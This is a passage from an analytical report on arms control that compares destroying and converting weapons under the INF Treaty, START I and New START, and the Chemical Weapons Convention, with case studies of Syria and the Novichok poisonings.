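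Russia's third complaint, about American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland, was more serious. These sites use a land-based version of the Mk-41, a naval launcher that can also fire Tomahawks. After the treaty ended, the US Army used a variant of the Mk-41 to build Typhon, a mobile Tomahawk launcher. That makes Russia's concern more reasonable, but does not show that the launchers in Romania and Poland were ready to fire Tomahawks. In October 2020 Vladimir Putin offered to let inspectors look for the 9M729 in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in exchange for inspections of the two sites. The governments never agreed on such an exchange.

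### New missiles since 2019

After the United States left the treaty in August 2019, Putin promised not to place missiles of the banned ranges in any region unless the United States did so first. The United States and its allies rejected a mutual pledge, saying Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia withdrew its promise on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry said the conditions for keeping it had "vanished", according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*.

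The ministry pointed to American deployments in Asia and plans for Europe (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). By then, Russia had used its own new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, in combat. The table lists the main missiles the two countries have tested or deployed.

| Missile | Country | Tests and deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 9M729 cruise missile | Russia | Four battalions reported in 2019, possibly five by 2025; fired at Ukraine |
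| Oreshnik ballistic missile | Russia | First fired at Ukraine in November 2024; units reported in Belarus in 2026 |
| Tomahawk, with Typhon launcher | United States | Typhon sent to the Philippines in 2024, and to Australia and Japan in 2025 |
| Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon | United States | First sent abroad in July 2025, to Australia |
| Precision Strike Missile | United States | Tested beyond 499 kilometres in October 2021 |

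Russia's surviving missile industry helped it build the Oreshnik. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) says the missile probably consists of the first two stages of an intercontinental missile similar to the Yars, with a different payload. Lewis and colleagues put its range at about 3,500 kilometres. Russia had never had to stop building intercontinental missiles, so it could adapt one instead of designing a new missile.

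Putin said in August 2025 that serial production of the Oreshnik had begun. In December, Lewis's team used satellite images to identify the missile's likely base in Belarus, a former airfield near Krichev in the east of the country. Ukraine's intelligence chief said in September 2026 that units of Russia's Oreshnik brigade were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). Two months later, Belarus's foreign minister called the deployment a "forced measure" in response to military build-up in the European Union (Mironov, 2026, *В МИД Белоруссии объяснили размещение "Орешника" в республике*).

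American plans for Europe have been less steady. In July 2024 the Biden administration said it would temporarily station a unit with Typhon launchers in Germany. By May 2026 the Trump administration had effectively dropped the plan (Höller, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*, 2026), reportedly in part because the Pentagon was concerned about provoking Russia (ntv, *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?*, 2026). In July Germany announced that it would buy Tomahawks itself and station them on its territory. German officials also expected to buy Typhon launchers, but would not disclose how many missiles or launchers (Reuters, *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability*, 2026).

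The new forces seem much smaller than the old ones, though secrecy prevents an exact comparison. In November 1987 the Soviet Union had 857 missiles of the banned ranges deployed at 79 bases, and the United States had 429 assigned to nine bases in Europe. Public reports since 2019 describe a few Russian battalions, one Oreshnik brigade and some American units sent abroad for exercises or training. The American missiles of 1987 carried nuclear warheads, whereas the United States says its new ground-launched missiles are conventional. Russia's Oreshnik can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

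### Crediting the destruction or the ban

The destruction arguably gave Europe almost 26 years without these missiles, from the elimination of the last SS-20 in May 1991 to the first reports of an operational 9M729 unit in February 2017.

But rebuilding would not have taken nearly that long. An American factory made the Pershing II's rocket motors from 1982 to 1987, so the United States built all 234 missiles in roughly five years. It started research on a new missile in late 2017, left the treaty in 2019, and sent Typhon abroad about five years after leaving. These are rough guides to reconstitution time, since neither project was an emergency. They suggest that, without a ban, either country could have had new missiles by the late 1990s if it had wanted them.

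The ban therefore did more than the destruction to prevent rebuilding in the years after that, although the end of the Cold War also gave both governments less reason to rebuild. When Russia did start again, the ban probably slowed it down. The United States dates the start of the secret 9M729 programme to the mid-2000s, so Russia took about a decade to deploy a missile that it could have tested openly without the treaty.

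Most of the missiles eliminated under the treaty were newer types. This undercuts the sceptical claim that the treaty merely cleared out ageing hardware, though not the related claim that it left both countries able to replace what they destroyed. The older SS-4, SS-5 and Pershing IA, which newer missiles had largely replaced or were replacing, made up only 324 of the 2,692 missiles, or about 12 per cent. The American missiles in Europe were so new that the United States had not finished deploying them. At Woensdrecht in the Netherlands, it closed a cruise missile base before any missiles had arrived.

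Destroying the missiles did little to prevent the United States and Russia from building new ones later. Both still had rocket factories, naval cruise missiles, warheads and experienced designers, so neither had to recover a lost technology.

Destroying the missiles would have mattered most if the treaty had collapsed early. If either country had left in 1992, it would have needed several years to rebuild its missiles, rather than take them out of storage. The timing also mattered because the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, seven months after the last SS-20 was destroyed, and six of the new states had sites covered by the treaty. If the missiles had still been at those sites, several new governments might have had to negotiate over who owned them and who would destroy them.

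That protection weakened over time. By 2019, any missiles the two countries had kept in storage would have been around 30 years old, and many would probably have needed new motors or electronics to be reliable. Having destroyed them in 1991 therefore made much less difference to a government leaving the treaty that late.

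## Converting or destroying: START I and New START

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy every missile it covered. Their treaties on longer-range nuclear forces only reduced those forces, and many of the bombers and submarines had other uses. Negotiators therefore sometimes allowed *conversion*, which means altering an item so that it can no longer perform the function the treaty limits, instead of eliminating it. For example, a bomber can be eliminated by sawing it into pieces, or converted by removing its nuclear wiring so that it can carry only non-nuclear bombs.

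The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) relied mainly on elimination. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and ran for 15 years, until December 2009. New START, which took effect in 2011, let both countries use conversion much more freely. When it expired in February 2026, they became legally free to reverse their conversions.

### What START I required

START I's instructions for each type of weapon are in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination*. (The federation is an American nonprofit that tracks nuclear forces.)

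| Item | What crews had to do | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile missile | Burn or blow up any stages that still held fuel; crush, flatten, halve or blow up the casings, nozzles and front section | Inspectors watched at a designated site |
| Road-mobile launcher | Remove the raising mechanism and halve its frame; cut at least 78 centimetres off the chassis | Inspectors watched at a designated site |
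| Missile silo | Remove the door and destroy the silo where it stood, by digging at least eight metres down or blasting at least six | Satellites could see it during the work (up to 180 days) and for 90 days afterwards |
| Submarine launch tubes | At a designated yard, remove the whole missile section, or cut out the tubes with the hull around them and halve the tubes | Satellites could see the boat during the work (up to 270 days for the section, 180 for the tubes), and for at least ten days more if crews had cut out the tubes |
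| Heavy bomber | At a designated site, cut off the tail, detach the wings and cut the fuselage in two where the wings join it | Satellites could see it during the work (up to 60 days) and for 90 days afterwards, unless inspectors came sooner |

Satellites could confirm a silo's destruction without anyone visiting, because a silo cannot move. Inspectors had to identify each mobile missile and watch crews destroy it, probably because a mobile missile can be kept out of sight in a shed.

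The counting rules gave governments a reason to finish destroying silos and bombers. An empty silo counted as if it held a missile until crews dug it out or blew it up. A bomber stopped counting as soon as crews cut off its tail at a point that was obviously not an assembly joint.

START I allowed some conversion. A country could keep a bomber for conventional (non-nuclear) missions if it modified every weapons bay and external attachment joint so that none could carry nuclear weapons. The bomber then had to go straight to a viewing site without flying, and the other side had 20 days to inspect it, according to the Federation of American Scientists text. A country could return a submarine to service after replacing the old hull section with a new one without launch tubes. The converted submarine had to look different from a missile submarine in satellite images, and it could not have any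 vertical tube wide enough for the country's smallest submarine-launched ballistic missile.

### Why New START set a lower standard

Under New START, a country could fill a silo with rubble, earth or gravel instead of blowing it up. It could leave a submarine's launch tubes in place and disable them by removing their hatches and *gas generators*, which push missiles out of the tubes. Crews only had to cut off a bomber's wing or tail, or cut its fuselage in two, to eliminate it. They still had to take the raising mechanism off a mobile launcher, but they no longer had to shorten the chassis. If the vehicle stayed in use, they had to repaint it so that satellites could tell it apart from a launcher.

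New START required converted items to be "incapable of employing" long-range missiles or nuclear weapons and let each country choose its own method of conversion. The country might have to demonstrate that method, but the other side had no right to reject it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019).

Cost was one reason for the change. The United States had 100 silos that had stood empty since 2005 or 2008 but still counted under START I because nobody had destroyed them. New START let the Air Force fill them with gravel instead. Russia had also reportedly complained that START I's procedures were expensive.

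The two governments were also less afraid of cheating. The Soviet Union had built dozens of long-range missiles a year in the 1980s, but Russia was adding fewer than ten a year when it negotiated New START. After 15 years of inspections, the United States was fairly confident it knew how many mobile missiles Russia had.

The United States also wanted to use some of its nuclear forces for conventional missions. It had refitted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but had left their missile compartments in place. START I therefore counted each submarine as if it still carried 24 missiles with eight warheads each, or 768 warheads in all. New START stopped counting the submarines once the United States had shown Russia that their tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles. Russia could re-inspect them up to six times to check that the United States had not changed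 them back. New START also stopped counting the B-1 bomber, which no longer carried nuclear weapons, after a similar demonstration.

### The dispute over Trident tubes and B-52H bombers

New START allowed each side 800 launchers and nuclear-capable bombers, of which 700 could be *deployed* (roughly, in service and, for launchers, loaded). The United States met these limits partly through conversion. It disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 remaining Trident missile submarines, or 56 in all. By Russia's count, it also converted 41 B-52H bombers to conventional use. Together, the tubes and bombers equalled about 12 per cent of the 800 limit.

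Russia objected in February 2018, on the day the limits took effect, that it could not confirm the tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. Vaddi and Acton (2020), both then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain the technical dispute and propose a settlement in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*.

To disable a Trident tube, the Americans removed parts needed for a launch and fixed a steel closure over the top. Russia argued that crews could easily take the closure off, and that it stopped inspectors from seeing whether the tube could still hold a missile. The United States would not let Russian inspectors check that the parts had been removed.

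The United States replied that New START did not require a conversion to be irreversible. As long as the treaty was in force, Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes were still disabled.

The treaty text partly supported each side. It let a country convert a launch tube by any of several methods, including removing the gas generators, so the American choice was probably legal. But it also required that the other party be able to confirm the result. If the result was ambiguous, the converting country had to give a demonstration, though the text did not require the demonstration to convince the other party.

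Russia's practical complaint was stronger than its legal one. A tube that could hold a missile again after some work in port is much like an empty launcher, and New START counted empty launchers towards the limit of 800. Vaddi and Acton believe the United States acted in good faith but would probably have made the same complaint if Russia had converted its tubes this way.

The dispute over bombers was harder to settle by technical means. American crews cut the B-52Hs' nuclear arming circuits and removed a switch needed to prepare a nuclear weapon for use. They left the attachment points for nuclear weapons in place because conventional weapons use them too. Russia said it could not verify that the converted bombers were unable to launch nuclear cruise missiles, and suggested keeping them at bases with no nuclear facilities. The United States refused. Vaddi and Acton read the proposal as a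 tacit admission that no change to the aircraft itself would satisfy Russia.

For the submarines, they recommended the method the United States had used on its four cruise missile boats. It had made the tubes shorter and narrower, and Russia had agreed that those tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles. A follow-on treaty would require every conversion to make the tube shorter, narrower or both, and would let inspectors look inside from above. The 56 disputed tubes would have to meet the new standard or count toward the treaty limits again.

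They considered the bombers a less serious problem and suggested that Russia accept the existing conversions. In return, each side would give every converted bomber an identifying number and notify the other side when one of these bombers went abroad or joined a major exercise. For future bomber types, only aircraft kept away from nuclear bases would be exempt. The two countries never negotiated the follow-on treaty, so nobody has tried these remedies.

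### What happened after New START expired

Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal between the two countries. Under that deal, neither would do anything drastic for six months, until early August, while they discussed a new agreement.

Besides converted tubes and bombers, the two countries could add stored warheads to their deployed forces. New START did not require either of them to destroy any warheads, and both met its limits partly by taking warheads off missiles and storing them. The estimates below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

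| Country | Step | Possible increase | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Load stored bombs and cruise missiles onto bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Days or weeks for the hundreds stored at bomber bases |
| United States | Put more warheads on submarine missiles | 400 to 500 warheads, realistically | Many months |
| United States | Reopen converted submarine tubes | 56 launchers | Several months, if not years |
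| United States | Add warheads to land-based missiles and refill 50 empty silos | Up to 400 warheads | Several years for the silos |
| Russia | Load stored weapons onto bombers | Hundreds of weapons | Relatively quick |
| Russia | Put more warheads on land-based missiles | About 400 warheads | No figure |
| Russia | Put more warheads on submarine missiles | 200 to 300 warheads | No figure |

Reopening the tubes is therefore one of the slower American options. If each of the 56 tubes received a missile with the current average of four or five warheads, the United States would gain 224 to 280 deployed warheads. It could add more than that, probably sooner, by fitting extra warheads to missiles already at sea. The stored warheads, which neither START I nor New START required anyone to destroy, posed a larger risk than the disputed conversions.

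In a law of July 2025, Congress provided $62 million to start reopening the tubes after 1 March 2026. Pentagon documents from February 2026 show that the department planned to use all of that law's $152.3 billion in military funding by the end of the fiscal year in September, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent*. The Federation of American Scientists expected significant opposition inside the government to reopening the tubes.

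There is no sign yet that the Navy has reopened any tubes. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, still counted 20 on each of the 14 boats, or 280 in total, according to Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026). Howard (2026), a naval officer, gave the same number per boat in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, published in the October issue of the US Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*. Either may have used the standard figure for the class rather than a fresh count, so the Navy could have reopened a few tubes.

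No public report has emerged that the United States has restored a converted B-52H to a nuclear role, or that either it or Russia has loaded stored warheads onto its missiles since the treaty expired. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because satellites cannot see the warheads under a missile's nose cone and the two governments stopped exchanging data on their forces in 2023.

Russia seems to have stayed at or near New START's limits until the end. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, told senators two days before it expired that Russia had kept to the limits despite suspending its participation. She added that Russia had the capacity and experience to load more warheads quickly (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment*, 2026). The US State Department, however, had thought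 that Russia may have gone over the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

### Restoring a converted item or replacing a destroyed one

If the $62 million covers all 56 tubes, reopening them would cost about $1.1 million per tube. That sum may not cover the whole job, and the missiles would cost extra.

If the United States had followed START I's rules and cut the tubes out, it would have had to rebuild part of each submarine or buy new boats to get them back. The Navy expects its next class of 12 missile submarines, the Columbia class, to cost $146.4 billion to build, according to *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026). That is $12.2 billion a boat, or about $760 million for each of its 16 tubes. This figure includes the rest of the submarine, so comparing it with the cost of reopening a tube exaggerates the difference. But reopening a tube would still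 be far cheaper even if it cost ten times what Congress has provided.

Reopening tubes would also be much faster than building new submarines. The Navy could reopen tubes in months or a few years, but it does not expect its first Columbia boat until the end of 2028, after many years of design and construction.

A B-52H with cut circuits needs only new wiring and a switch to carry nuclear weapons again. A B-52 sawn through at the wings will never fly again. Because Boeing delivered the last B-52 in 1962, the Air Force would have to replace it with a B-21, which is only just entering production.

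The difference between converting and destroying is smaller for silos. The United States kept 50 empty silos in working order, but putting missiles back into them would take several years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Blowing up a silo would probably add less delay than destroying a submarine's missile section, because a country that has to wait years for missiles could build new silos in the meantime.

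### The case for conversion

Governments will agree to convert some things they would refuse to destroy. Under START I, as the Congressional Research Service puts it, the United States had to "essentially destroy an entire submarine" before its missile tubes stopped counting toward the treaty's limits. Removing 56 tubes from the count that way would have meant scrapping at least three submarines. The United States wanted to keep all 14, partly because a larger fleet is harder for an enemy to find and destroy. If START I's method had been the only one available, it might well have insisted on a higher limit.

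Conversion also preserves equipment that has other uses. The United States has kept its B-1s, its converted B-52Hs and four submarines that carry conventional cruise missiles. States negotiating a treaty to limit nuclear weapons have little reason to destroy a bomber's ability to drop conventional bombs.

Some officials may like conversion because they can undo it, much as Christopher Ford values the American reserve of stored warheads. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, by then a White House official, said that the United States might need to deploy more nuclear weapons in the coming years and had to be ready to do so. But a cut that is easy to reverse gives a rival less protection once the treaty ends.

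### When conversion is good enough

The American and Russian experience suggests that conversion can replace elimination if restoring the item takes longer than the other side needs to notice and respond. The other side must also be able to confirm the change by examining the item itself, without taking the owner's word that certain parts are missing.

The four cruise missile submarines clearly met the second condition, because their tubes were too short and narrow to hold a ballistic missile. Nobody has published an estimate of how long it would take to enlarge the tubes again, but the work would involve more than removing a cover.

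The Trident tubes failed the second condition because Russia could not see inside them. They may have met the first, because reversing the conversion would keep a submarine in port for months, and Russia could use that time to load its own stored warheads. But Russia would have to notice the work, and since the treaty expired, the US Navy has had no duty to do it where satellites can see.

The B-52H conversions were the weakest because the wiring is hidden inside the aircraft and restoring it could be fairly quick, although there is no public estimate of how long it would take. But the United States already has other bombers that it could load with nuclear weapons within days or weeks, so the converted ones would add little to a sudden build-up.

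A conversion that fails either condition can still be acceptable while inspectors have access. This was the core of the American reply to Russia, and it was reasonable for a treaty in force. But the argument no longer holds after a state leaves, because inspections end too. Under New START, Russia lost the chance to check the tubes even earlier, when it suspended its participation three years before the treaty expired.

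Easily reversed conversions are a poor choice for the first steps of a front-loaded agreement. If an agreement does start with conversions, it should require a physical change that would take a long time to undo, such as narrowing a launch tube. The same test applies to chemical weapons factories that switch to civilian production, and would apply to data centres that switch from AI to other work.

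A conversion can also become permanent when the converted equipment is retired. The disabled Trident tubes are useful only while their submarines remain in service, and the Navy is about to replace those submarines. The 12 new Columbia submarines will have 192 tubes in total, 43 per cent fewer than the 336 built into the older boats. Howard notes that the shape of the hull fixes that number for half a century. To add tubes, the Navy would have to build more submarines, and a Pentagon official told Congress in April 2026 that it may buy three more.

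## Chemical weapons: destroying stockpiles and factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, requires its members to destroy every chemical weapon they own and to destroy or convert the factories that made them. The nuclear treaties, by contrast, let the United States and Russia keep thousands of weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the Convention's inspections.

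No member has ever left the convention. The OPCW (2023) counted 193 member states. The four countries outside the convention were Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, and none of them had ever been a member. The convention's history is therefore evidence about whether destroying a weapon under inspection keeps it from coming back, not about what happens when a state withdraws. Russia and Syria are the hard cases, because both gave up everything they had declared, and investigators or other governments later accused both of using chemical weapons.

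### What members must destroy

Members must destroy toxic agents, the chemicals they stocked to make them, the munitions built to spread them and the production facilities. This includes empty bombs designed to carry a toxic agent.

Whether a chemical counts as a weapon often depends on its purpose. A city may keep chlorine to treat drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army drops it on people. Members therefore never had to give up chlorine or most other industrial chemicals.

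A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons. The treaty text in FAS's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV* requires the declaration to give the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of every storage site and a detailed inventory. Inspectors then check the sites against the declaration. Every later step depends on the declaration being complete, as it did with the INF missile counts.

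### Incineration and neutralisation

Each state chooses its own method of destruction, but the convention forbids dumping weapons at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits. The United States burned its weapons at five of its nine sites. A typical incineration plant worked like this:

1. Machines behind blast-proof walls removed the fuses and explosive charges.
2. They punched a hole in each munition and drained the agent into a tank.
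3. A furnace burned the liquid agent at nearly 1,500°C, and an afterburner destroyed any traces left in the gas.
4. Other furnaces burned the explosives and heated the empty metal bodies to at least 538°C for 15 minutes.
5. Scrubbers and filters cleaned the exhaust while instruments checked it for agent.

People living near some of the depots feared the smoke, and in the 1990s Congress ordered the Army to look for alternatives. The other four sites used *neutralisation*, which breaks the agent down with water or an alkaline solution. At Pueblo, Colorado, where the Army stored shells filled with mustard agent, the process had six steps:

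1. Robots took out the explosives.
2. Machines washed the mustard out of each shell with high-pressure water.
3. Operators mixed it with hot water in a reactor and then added an alkaline solution.
4. They tested the liquid and kept it in the reactor until hardly any agent remained.
5. Bacteria digested the main product, thiodiglycol.
6. A furnace heated the empty shells, which then went for scrap.

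The fifth step was needed because the plant had turned the mustard into thiodiglycol, which can be used to make mustard again and is on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals.

OPCW inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they were running. They counted arriving munitions, compared the numbers with the inventory, watched the work directly or by camera, and checked measurements and samples of the agent.

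### What "essentially irreversible" means

The convention defines destruction as turning chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons, but it does not define that phrase further. Walker (2024), who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office for 35 years, explains in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* that a chemist would take it to mean breaking the bonds that make the molecule toxic. Someone might still recover an ingredient from the waste, such as the arsenic in the agent lewisite, but it would be easier to start afresh.

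This is close to the old nuclear benchmark that Pilat recalls. The convention's phrase has caused less trouble than the IAEA's "practically irrecoverable", probably because burned nerve agent contains nothing as scarce as plutonium. But meeting the standard only puts a state back where it would be if it had never made the agent, except that the state still knows how to make it.

For munitions, the convention drops the word "essentially" and requires a state to make them unusable "in an irreversible manner". Crews can crush an artillery shell or cut a bomb in half and send the metal for recycling. Walker points out that a factory could still recast the metal into new shells, which is one reason the convention also allows short-notice inspections.

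### 72,304 tonnes, 11 years late

On 7 July 2023, crews at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky destroyed the last American chemical munition, a sarin rocket. The OPCW then confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, which totalled 72,304 tonnes. Almost all of this had belonged to Russia, which declared about 40,000 tonnes, and the United States, which declared nearly 30,000.

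The largest owners of chemical weapons finished destroying them very late. The convention gave members ten years from April 1997, plus an extension of up to five. Uzumcu (2024), who became head of the OPCW in 2010, recalls that as the final deadline approached in 2012, members had no legal basis for extending it again. After long and sometimes fierce debates, they let these states continue past the deadline as long as they were more open about their progress. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States almost six years later.

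Destroying chemical weapons safely is slow. The Blue Grass plant took four years to destroy about 500 tonnes (SpaceWar), and the whole American effort took more than 30 (VOA). The New York Times reported in 2023 that the effort cost close to $42 billion, against an early estimate of about $1.4 billion. The actual cost works out to roughly $1.4 million a tonne.

Destroying a chemical arsenal can take longer than building one, unlike stuffing nuclear pits with wire. This is a weakness if the aim is to finish before anyone leaves. Throughout those 26 years, either country could have left on 90 days' notice and kept whatever remained. In early 2012 the United States still had about a tenth of its stockpile, or nearly 3,000 tonnes. The process succeeded because both governments stayed in the convention and kept paying for the destruction.

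The 2023 milestone covered only declared stockpiles. The convention has separate rules for old weapons and for those that one country abandoned in another. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items that its forces left in China, with about 25,000 remaining, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

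### Factories destroyed and factories converted

Under the rules in OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, a state must shut down its chemical weapons factories within 90 days of joining, long before it has to demolish them. Workers disconnect the production equipment, bolt metal plates across the pipes and block road and rail access for heavy transport. Inspectors visit in the following month. The state then has up to ten years to demolish factories that made the most dangerous agents and up to five years to demolish the others, with inspectors watching. It must destroy both the buildings and the equipment, including any moulds made specially for chemical munitions.

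States can convert chemical weapons factories to civilian work instead of demolishing them. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities before 2026. Inspectors confirmed that 74 had been demolished and the other 23 had been converted to permitted uses.

The convention makes it difficult to convert a weapons factory to civilian use. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council recommends whether to approve each request. The owner must destroy the specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguish the building from an ordinary chemical plant. The converted plant may not handle the agents and main ingredients on the convention's two strictest lists, and it needs special permission to make other highly toxic chemicals. These rules are meant to make the plant no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any other civilian plant.

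Inspectors keep extensive rights of access to converted factories for ten years. The treaty left its members to decide what happened next, and Russia opposed any further checks. Walker recounts that in 2012 the members compromised on at least one more inspection, followed by five years of monitoring. According to the OPCW, inspectors visited one converted factory in Russia and another in Iraq under this rule in the winter of 2025–26.

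These conversions are harder to reverse than those of the B-52H, because the owner has to replace destroyed equipment rather than reconnect a few wires. But an ordinary chemical plant is still a useful starting point for a government that wants to make weapons. Demolishing the other 74 factories did not remove that option either, since a state could start with a plant that had never made weapons.

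### Syria: what the declaration left out

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried all of it out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war. An American crew neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. Inspectors confirmed the demolition of all 27 factories that Syria had declared.

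In April 2017, Syrian government forces dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed about 90 people. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. If so, Syria had kept back part of that stockpile rather than rebuilding what it had destroyed.

Government forces also attacked with chlorine, which Syria had never had to surrender. OPCW investigators blamed the air force for dropping chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. In January 2026 they found reasonable grounds to blame it for an October 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita, in which a helicopter dropped a pressurised cylinder that injured 35 people.

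The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration from the start. Between 2014 and the fall of Assad in December 2024, it raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved only seven. It could not find the missing weapons on its own because it depended on a hostile government for information and access.

The new government has been far more cooperative. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of over 100 undeclared sites that may have been involved in the programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They had found chemical warfare agents in buried barrels and received tens of thousands of pages of documents.

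The largest discovery came that month, when Syrian teams and OPCW inspectors found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with raw ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces had used in sarin (The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026)). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the Security Council in June that some of the rockets were of the type fired at Ghouta.

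Syria then declared another factory, two storage sites, some empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August, inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, Nakamitsu said in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). This was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The bombs were empty, but they could have been filled under Assad. The search continues, and in early November inspectors identified equipment apparently used to make or deliver chemical weapons (Ibrahim, in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

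A smaller episode shows why inspectors need to witness destruction. In January 2026 they went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard the inspectors saw parts that may have come from the cylinders, but they could no longer confirm how many cylinders there had been or what they had held. The Syrian government opened an investigation.

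The first premise of front-loading, that the state has really completed the act, was therefore false in Syria. The case provides little evidence about how quickly a state can rebuild. Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals was still worthwhile, because otherwise Assad's forces would have had far more sarin ingredients for the rest of the war, and armed groups might have captured some of them.

### Novichok: small amounts and missing declarations

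Inspectors confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. In March 2018 someone put a nerve agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal's home in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter Yulia survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same nerve agent.

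It was a *Novichok*, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in the 1970s and 1980s. OPCW laboratories confirmed the British identification. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies this and has never declared any Novichok agents or factories that made them.

The convention's lists did not name Novichok agents until 2020, though its general definition already made them illegal as weapons. Inspectors in Russia were checking the destruction of about 40,000 tonnes of older agents, and that work could not have revealed a few bottles of something else. The public evidence does not show whether the Salisbury poison came from an old hidden stock or a new batch, but destroying the declared stockpile would not have prevented either.

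A newer case involves a poison that was never part of any known arsenal. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South American frog, and chemists have made it since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. The head of the OPCW replied that using any toxic chemical to kill people makes it a chemical weapon. Russia rejects this accusation too.

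### How quickly a state could make them again

How quickly a state could make chemical weapons again depends mostly on the amount it wants. A government with good chemists could probably make enough for an assassination within weeks or months, and few outsiders would have a chance to notice. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made small batches of sarin within about a year of starting, although the plant it built to produce tonnes never worked properly.

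Producing larger quantities takes longer. Iraq began building its main chemical weapons complex in 1981, with much imported equipment, and was using mustard agent against Iran by 1983. The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 and started again in December 1987, about two years after Congress approved the money. Part of that delay was political, because Congress had barred final assembly before October 1987.

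A state with a modern chemical industry already has trained staff, corrosion-resistant equipment and suppliers, so it might produce tonnes of agent in less than a year. This is a rough guess, because no such state has tried to rebuild an arsenal after giving up its weapons. As with the delay at Yongbyon, even a full year may be too short for other governments to notice and respond.

To build an arsenal like those of the Cold War, a state would need factories running for years, lines for filling munitions, guarded bunkers, and troops trained and equipped to fight in contaminated areas. All of that would be hard to hide from satellites and defectors. The 70-odd munitions found in Syria show that a small cache can stay hidden for more than a decade, but no state is known to have secretly rebuilt a stockpile of thousands of tonnes after destroying it.

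Destruction is not the only reason for this. Many armies had come to see chemical weapons as awkward and of limited use against protected troops, and the ban still applies. The OPCW also monitors civilian industry, and in 2025 it carried out 200 inspections at chemical plants in 39 countries. It planned 210 for 2026 but warned that costs and poor security might prevent it from completing them. Members can also demand a short-notice *challenge inspection* anywhere in another member's territory, but no state is known to have done so.

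The clearest benefit of destroying stockpiles is that a state that leaves the convention late has fewer weapons to keep. If Russia had left in 1998, it would have kept about 40,000 tonnes of agent, much of it already in munitions. If it left today, it would have none of that stockpile. It might have a small secret supply and could start production at once, but it would still need years to replace what it destroyed.

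## Uranium, plutonium and Iran: what survived when agreements failed

A state that gives up its nerve agent can make more from ordinary industrial chemicals. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are much harder to produce, so disposing of them ought to have a longer effect. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States made one agreement to dispose of weapons uranium and another for plutonium. They completed the first, but the second collapsed with very little done. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal allows a closer comparison, because one government took some steps that were hard to undo and others it could reverse fairly easily.

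### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

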